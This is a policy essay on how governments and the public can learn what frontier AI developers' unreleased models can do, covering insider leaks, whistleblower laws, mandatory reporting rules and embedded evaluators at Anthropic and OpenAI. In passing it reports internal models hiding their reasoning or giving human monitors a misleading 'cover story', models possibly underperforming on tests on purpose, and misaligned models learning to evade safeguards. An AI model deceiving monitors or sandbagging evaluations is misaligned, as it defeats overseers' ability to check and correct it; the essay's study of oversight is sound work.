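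Professional networks such as LinkedIn cover more people and show their previous and later employers. The venture capital firm SignalFire used such profiles in its 2025 report on technology workers and found that 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

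Those figures are now more than a year old, and hiring patterns can change within weeks. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered AI researchers enormous sums to join its new superintelligence laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 recruits in a memo to staff, seven of them from OpenAI.

A ratio of moves can also mislead when the companies differ in size. If one company has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and 2% of each group move to the other company in a year, 60 people join the smaller company and 20 join the larger one. The flow is three to one in the smaller company's favour, even though engineers at both are equally likely to leave.

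Even a real preference for one employer is only weak evidence of a hidden lead. Researchers may join a company because they have heard its internal models are excellent, but they may also want better pay, more chips or a boss they like. Anthropic's listing makes its future departures harder to interpret, because some employees will leave when they can sell their shares, whatever they think of its models.

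Headcount has been a reasonable measure of research effort as long as people did nearly all the research, but it becomes less useful as AI does more. Tadepalli's model adds human and AI labour together and raises the total to the power 0.55. Suppose a developer stays at 1,000 researchers and its research compute doesn't change. If its AI systems do as much work as another 1,000 researchers, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast as without the AI. If they do the work of 9,000, it is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast.

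The same change makes a hiring freeze ambiguous. A freeze used to suggest that a company was short of money or ideas, but it could now also mean that its AI systems have made new recruits unnecessary. If a freeze is equally likely in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and outsiders learn nothing about capability from it.

### What more than two dozen sources told Axios

People inside a company can describe its models directly, and the Axios report of November 24, 2026 is an example of what outsiders can learn from them. The report relied on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. According to the report, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or gave human monitors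 a misleading "cover story".

Mills also reported that the internal models had not yet reached the point of far surpassing people in virtually every field. The report is more useful for including this, because it gives a rough upper limit on the models' capability as well as a lower one.

In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputed the size of the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial supports the sources a little, but a company may prefer not to discuss an unreleased model even when a story about it is wrong.

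Readers could check little in the report. It leaves out how many sources worked for each company, how many had used the models themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. It also gives no test score to support "far more powerful" and doesn't identify the models the sources meant. In August, Anthropic's own figures had put Model 2 only a month ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index, but much further ahead at substituting for the company's researchers. A researcher who used Model 2 every day could honestly have called it far more powerful, and someone describing a newer model with a year's lead might have used the same words.

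A large number of sources is weaker evidence if they all learned the same things in the same way. Suppose each source was twice as likely to give this account if it was true as if it was false. Twenty-four independent sources would multiply the odds that it was true by 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. But if all of them had formed their opinions at the same three internal demonstrations, the right multiplier might be closer to 2³ = 8. An analyst who started at a 20% probability would then reach 67%.

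The sources also chose to talk. An employee frightened by a model has more reason to contact a journalist than one who found it disappointing, so a reporter will probably hear from too many frightened employees. Interviewing more volunteers does not remove this bias.

Public evidence supports parts of the story. Mills points to the mathematical proofs and writes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Outsiders can examine those events without trusting an anonymous source, although one hack or proof shows only some of what a model can do.

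Leaked documents are often easier to use than leaked opinions because outsiders can check their figures against other evidence, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's capacity. Even precise figures can mislead, as early reports of OpenAI's revenue did.

### A resignation and three dismissals

A named insider is easier to assess than an anonymous one. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Coxon's resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who usually disagree about AI backed the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would also testify to the New York City Council, whose speaker,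 Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described Coxon's warning about AI escaping human control. Readers could judge the warning partly by Coxon's experience, which they can't do with an anonymous source. But it was mainly a forecast, and people who agree about what today's models can do may still disagree about whether future ones will escape.

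OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows what can happen to staff whose work involves contact with outsiders. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on its safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. The three published a letter a week later, and OpenAI replied the next day.

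Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the hack independently. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak says that OpenAI cited, only verbally, the way Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak objected: "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Balesni in an exit call that it no longer trusted Balesni and that Balesni had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

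Wang's case involved an executive's email account. She says OpenAI gave her access to the account for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, which published an article on September 1 about how hard the model was to monitor.

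OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had repeatedly violated company policy, and that their dealings with an outside evaluator were not the only occasions on which they had mishandled information. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside evaluators in the company. METR declined to comment.

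Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three former employees have an interest in how people see them. Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule about information while doing useful work with an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

Whoever is right, employees who stayed may now be more careful. The letter says that current staff are afraid to speak, and Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the easiest response is to say less to everyone. Publishing the specific violations might reassure staff who had done nothing similar, but it could also expose the private information that OpenAI says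 it is protecting.

Staff also risk losing money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up nearly $2 million of vested OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

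### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect reports of lawbreaking, and having a very capable model isn't illegal. The table compares two sets of rules now in force with the main US federal proposal.

| Rules | Who can report | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Employees, but only some of them can report a danger that breaks no law | Violations of the law, and specific dangers of catastrophe | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company |
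| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors in a later version | Violations, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | Congress, federal authorities and managers |

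None of these protects an employee who reports only that an internal model is much more capable than the public one. The employee would have to connect the capability with a danger or a violation.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition, set out in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it applies to models that a company never releases. The risk must also be one of three kinds: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or escape from human control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack is not covered if a person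 directs the model to carry it out, however much damage it does.

The whistleblower protection in California's new AI safety law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. A pretraining researcher might know far more about a model's abilities than safety staff do and still not qualify. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, one critic said that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company.

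Under California law, employees may find it easier to report a capability by reporting a false statement about it. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a violation to the government. Suppose a company publicly said that none of its models could give expert help with a biological weapon, while its own tests showed that an internal model could. An employee who reported this violation would also be reporting the capability. If the company had said nothing about the model, the employee would probably have to rely on one of the company's other duties under SB 53.

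SB 53, as published on FindLaw, does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR among those who may receive a protected report about catastrophic risk. It would therefore not by itself protect the people who spoke to Mills, or an employee whose employer objected to a conversation with METR. Large developers must also let the relevant staff report problems anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but outsiders learn nothing from this unless somebody decides to publish the reports.

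An employee who qualifies for protection has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A lawsuit for damages would be a greater deterrent than the fine of $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

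The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former employees and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Staff can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But they still need a breach to report, and the AI Act mainly governs systems that companies sell or use in the EU. The directive would probably do little to help an employee in San Francisco who wanted to describe a model used only inside the company.

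Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page updated in June 2026, showed it still in its first committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of August, both versions were still proposals.

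The federal proposal would cover a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee can use that standard. A researcher who thought an internal model could break into power stations could therefore report this to Congress without having to identify a law the company had broken. Someone who knew only that the model sped up its developer's AI research by a year would have a harder case, unless that speed was itself a danger to national security. If a company retaliated, the employee could get their job back and receive twice the lost pay.

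Securities law gives staff of listed developers another option. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An Anthropic employee with evidence that the company had misled investors about an internal model might therefore get both protection and a reward. Reporting a secret model that the company had never misrepresented would not qualify.

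METR argued in 2025 that developers should disclose dangerous capabilities even in models they keep internal, and should adopt much stronger whistleblower protections to assure the public that they do. It did not want developers to publish everything, because keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. A law that let staff tell a qualified agency about a model's capability, but not publish the details, would fit this position. It would inform officials about frontier capability, but not necessarily the public.

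### How often insiders expose a secret

The best evidence of how often insiders reveal what their employers want to hide comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

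Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who reports a dangerous model under SB 53 gets no such reward.

These percentages include only discovered frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stayed hidden. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under intense scrutiny, so frauds already under way were more likely to come out. If fraud was equally common at other companies, the lower rate of discovery there shows how much usually escapes notice. The economists concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. Even that may be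 too high, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some.

Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose roughly 6% of all corporate frauds (17% × 1/3). The figure for hidden AI models could be higher, because researchers may be proud of a powerful model and like to talk about it, whereas few people boast about false accounts. It could also be lower, because auditors and regulators look for fraud, but nobody is required to look for an unreleased model.

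The physicist David Robert Grimes took a more mathematical approach in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose that n people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so

probability of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 500 people and a p of 0.1%, the result is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. Grimes estimated p at roughly four in a million, about 250 times lower. The table shows how much this difference changes the result.

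| People who know | Exposure in a year if p is 0.1% | Exposure in a year if p is four in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2% |

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. Leaving out secrets that nobody exposed pushes the estimate up. But for the surveillance programme Grimes counted about 30,000 people, roughly the whole staff of the National Security Agency, and many of them probably knew nothing about it. Including them pushes the estimate down. Grimes also meant four in a million to favour the conspirators, so it is better treated as a low estimate than as a typical value.

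AI companies seem to leak far more than that. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had 25,000 employees between them, 25 employees talking to one journalist for a single story would be 0.1% of the total. Some of Mills's sources may have worked elsewhere, but the true rate would still be far above Grimes's figure. But p depends on the secret. An employee who will anonymously tell a reporter that a model is frightening may refuse to hand over its test results, which the company can treat as trade secrets. So outsiders may be quite likely to hear that a strong model exists but much less likely to learn how strong it is.

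The formula also assumes that employees' decisions are independent, but colleagues work for the same managers, own the same shares and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's staff are so unhappy that each has a 1% probability of leaking in a year, and a 90% chance that nobody would consider it. The average p is still 0.1%, but the probability of exposure with 500 people falls from 39% to about 10%. With 5,000 people it is still about 10%, whereas the formula gives 99%.

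A company can also reduce n by telling fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, but most did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its bioweapons programme from the West until defectors described it. AI developers have found this kind of secrecy difficult because so many researchers need to use the latest model. If AI systems took over most of the research, a company might need to tell only 50 people what its best model could do, and even if p were 0.1%, the chance of a leak in any year would be about 5%.

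## The view that only compulsory reporting will do

If only a few dozen people know what a developer's best model can do, leaks may not reveal it, and the company's chips and financial accounts won't either. Some people conclude that the law must require developers to report on their internal models.

Their main argument is that companies may choose not to report when governments and the public most need to know. Anthropic chose to publish figures for Model 2 when the model was about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index. A company with a two-year lead, or with a model that frightened its own staff, would have much more reason to keep quiet. The California Legislature gave a plainer reason in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025): "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

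Compulsory reports could also make the proxies more useful, because a regulator with test scores for internal models could keep checking how well spending or chip counts predict capability.

### The federal duty of 2023

The United States briefly required AI developers to report on their systems whether or not they released them. President Biden created this requirement on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry.

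The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, to tell the Commerce Department about the work, its security measures, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

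If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would reach the other threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The order covered large training runs and facilities that could complete one in a month. A company had to report a run even if it did not plan to sell the resulting model. The reports went to officials, but the public did not see them.

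In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress.

State law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold, but it is much less selective now. By Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, the company could have completed a run of that size in about two and a half days using all of them. The threshold still helps determine who must report, but crossing it is no longer much evidence of who is ahead.

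### What current laws require

The table compares the internal-use requirements of the main rules now in force or about to take effect, and of the leading federal bill.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient | Timing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation |
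| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same summary | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A general safety framework and, for models on the market, a detailed report that includes their use in developing other models | European AI Office | By release, with updates after important changes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
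| FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use | Commerce Department, in confidence, and state attorneys general who ask | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the California and New York laws. It mainly adds a requirement that large developers undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such rule in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

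Late amendments to California's law removed assessments of internal use from what companies must publish and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The lower maximum equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

New York originally passed a broader bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it was not specific enough, and the final version follows California's law much more closely, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. They must give the state their identity, contact details and, if they are privately held, information about their owners, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing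 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states ask whether an incident involved internal use.

Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory funded by investors and selling nothing could train the strongest model in the world without having to send California a quarterly summary. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would have few other duties while the model stayed internal. Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, could be in this position. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold, but it also would not cover a company with no revenue.

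The EU's code of practice is voluntary. Signing it gives a company an accepted way to comply with the AI Act, while those that don't sign, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other means. The Act itself imposes a reporting duty close to the American one of 2023, requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It is less clear whether this applies to a model that the provider never puts on the market.

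### Where internal models escape

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a 2025 federal bill as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps.

One gap is unclear scope. Both state laws expect a company to review its safety measures before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines "extensively". The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban companies from deploying models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

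Under EU law, a company that supplies an AI system only for its own use still counts as putting it into service. A recital, or explanatory passage, adds that a model should count as being on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that companies use internally in the EU. Yet they expect regulators to receive only the general safety framework for those models, because the detailed report is due when a model goes on the market. If the recital applies, the detailed report should be due as well, but nobody has tested this.

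Another gap comes from assessing a changing system at fixed times. A company might test a model in January, retrain it and add tools every day in February, and decide that no single change was important enough to disclose. By the time it files its next summary, the model could be quite different. California and New York let each company set its own criteria for a substantial modification. The EU code requires a new assessment when a company has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds, but again the company judges this first.

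Regulators may also not know enough to ask for more information. The 2025 federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights. But the department might not notice a company that had never released anything, and so would never send it a request. New York's register will name the developers but not list their internal models. This problem is more serious for a secretive newcomer than for current leaders such as OpenAI, which regulators already know about. Officials might find a newcomer by tracing large purchases of chips.

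Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without recommending one. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work. That threshold matches the danger well, but a regulator would find it hard to verify. The law could instead apply once the company has used a certain amount of computing to run the model. That would be easier to check, but a heavily used model is not necessarily dangerous. Regulators could also demand the underlying test data instead of a summary.

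### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued the following March that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

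Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it in that form. The institute wanted the draft to override less state law and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

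Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, with Trahan among the sponsors. For internal models, it would keep roughly the same quarterly summaries as the state laws and add more ways to check them. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their risks continuously, including those from internal use. The organisation could see unredacted records and would report to the government at least every six months.

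The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In return, states could no longer require developers, under their own laws, to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

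The bill would let Commerce raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. This flaw could grow with time, because if better training methods let a developer reach the frontier with less computing, its model could fall outside the law.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. New York has meanwhile opened its register, so large developers there are preparing to comply with a law that Congress may soon override.

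### What a useful report would contain

The state laws let companies decide what goes into a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that every developer should answer. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. The table gives examples of the disclosures, the risks and ways to reduce them.

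| Category | What to disclose | Risks of disclosure | Ways to reduce the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones and differ from them; scores on tests of AI research; the share of the computing for running models in-house that goes to them | Rivals could learn of a new training run or speed up their own research; testing takes effort | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish relative figures |
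| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Rivals could copy working methods; high autonomy could attract criticism | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted evaluators |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to evade the safeguards; poor results could embarrass the company | Be open about how training shapes behaviour, but keep details of the monitors private |
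| Governance | Banned uses; staff rules; roughly how many people have access and how senior they are; how often policies change | Companies could avoid looking closely at themselves, or excuse weak practices by pointing to weaker rivals | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues want a report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. For companies that find the full list too demanding, they give priority to four questions, which ask about:

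- the worrying behaviour a company monitors and how it would respond
- the safety measures it has in place
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews
- how its internal models' capabilities differ "broadly" from those of its public ones

The last of these is a question about the release gap, which makes the shortlist more useful for measuring the frontier than any of the state laws. But a company could answer it vaguely, and the shortlist doesn't include the benchmark scores that would make the answer precise.

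*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a more detailed standard. A developer would have to argue that its internal use is acceptably safe, considering both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one. For each, the developer would discuss means (could the model or employee do serious harm?), motive (would they be inclined to?) and opportunity (would the safeguards let them?). Details of the safeguards against employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide.

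The evidence about means is the most relevant to measuring capability. The standard suggests reporting scores on hard benchmarks, or a combined score such as the ECI. It also lists measures of how much AI contributes to research inside the company:

- the fraction of real software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete
- the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance
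- the computing spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- spending on running AI models for research, compared with researchers' salaries

If several developers reported such figures in the same way, an official could compare them. In the invented example of three developers, the official would see the ten-month lead that is not visible in A's public scores. But a regulator would have to insist on the figures, because Delaney and colleagues do not expect every report to include every item. The scores could also be too low if a model deliberately underperformed on its tests.

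The standard also requires faster reporting than the state laws. A company would have 14 days to report a new model or change that undermined its previous safety argument, and would file quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. If the company had filed a quarterly summary the day before that internal use began, its next one could have arrived in late May. Under the 14-day rule, a regulator would have known about the model by March 10.

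### How much compulsion would reveal

Only a few officials would see most of these reports. SB 53 exempts the summaries of internal use from public-records requests and limits access to staff with "a specific need to know". It expressly lets California's emergency office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries. An official could therefore learn that one company had pulled far ahead and have no clear way to warn lawmakers. However, a company will probably describe its model more frankly if its rivals can't read the description.

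Reports about danger may also reveal little about capability. Under SB 53, each company defines its own risk thresholds. Two companies could both honestly report a low risk of catastrophe even if one had a model a year ahead of the other's, perhaps because the stronger model had better safeguards. A model that doubled the speed of research might barely appear in a summary about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. To compare companies, a regulator would need them to run the same tests on their strongest internal models, with similar tools and computing power, which no state law requires.

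Geography limits what any regulator can learn. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It is unclear whether EU law covers a model that an American company uses only in California, and an American law is unlikely to secure quarterly reports from a laboratory in Beijing. This matters less while American companies have most of the computing power and the best-known models. But if a Chinese developer secretly took the lead, reports from American companies would mislead officials about the frontier.

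Even a company covered by the law may not tell the whole truth. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against them. That seems optimistic for state law. The fines are small, SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and officials receive a summary they cannot independently check. A larger fine, such as the EU's 3% of turnover, would help only if the company thought someone might discover the truth. Whistleblowers may sometimes reveal it, but the first state-required audits will not begin until 2028.

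## The view that evaluators must work inside the companies

A regulator who receives only a summary cannot know what the company left out. Some people therefore want embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access to its data, systems and staff as employees. Information about chips and budgets gives only an upper bound on what a developer could have built, and leaks and filings depend on what insiders choose to disclose. An embedded evaluator can check the company's account of its models against the raw figures.

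Anthropic's August risk report is the best example so far of why this matters. The company published the report, which covers the period to July 15, on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

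The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a factor of two was also the threshold in the company's safety policy. Readers of "not yet" would have assumed that Anthropic was still below that threshold, when the company privately thought it might already be above it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

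METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In a review that May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was of little use as evidence of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### The arrangements of late 2026

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though bank examiners have legal powers and METR is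 there by invitation.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, though both have less access and more limited rights to publish. It had committed to stronger outside assessment in September, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a similar pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A developer could satisfy that pledge by having an evaluator test a finished model for a week, so the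 accord alone doesn't guarantee that evaluators will see a developer's internal models.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. If capability rises 18 points a year, the pace implied by Anthropic's figures for Model 2, a finding published three months late would understate the frontier by 4.5 points.

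### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest example of what such access can produce. The work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on headcount, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic also provided forecasts for a future model and measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks).

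METR's main finding, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, applied to tasks that someone can define clearly and grade. Most but not all of the team accepted it.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
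| The same growth under other analytic choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the AECI result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR includes and how it assumes task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to what the benchmarks alone can show, and its low end would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up.

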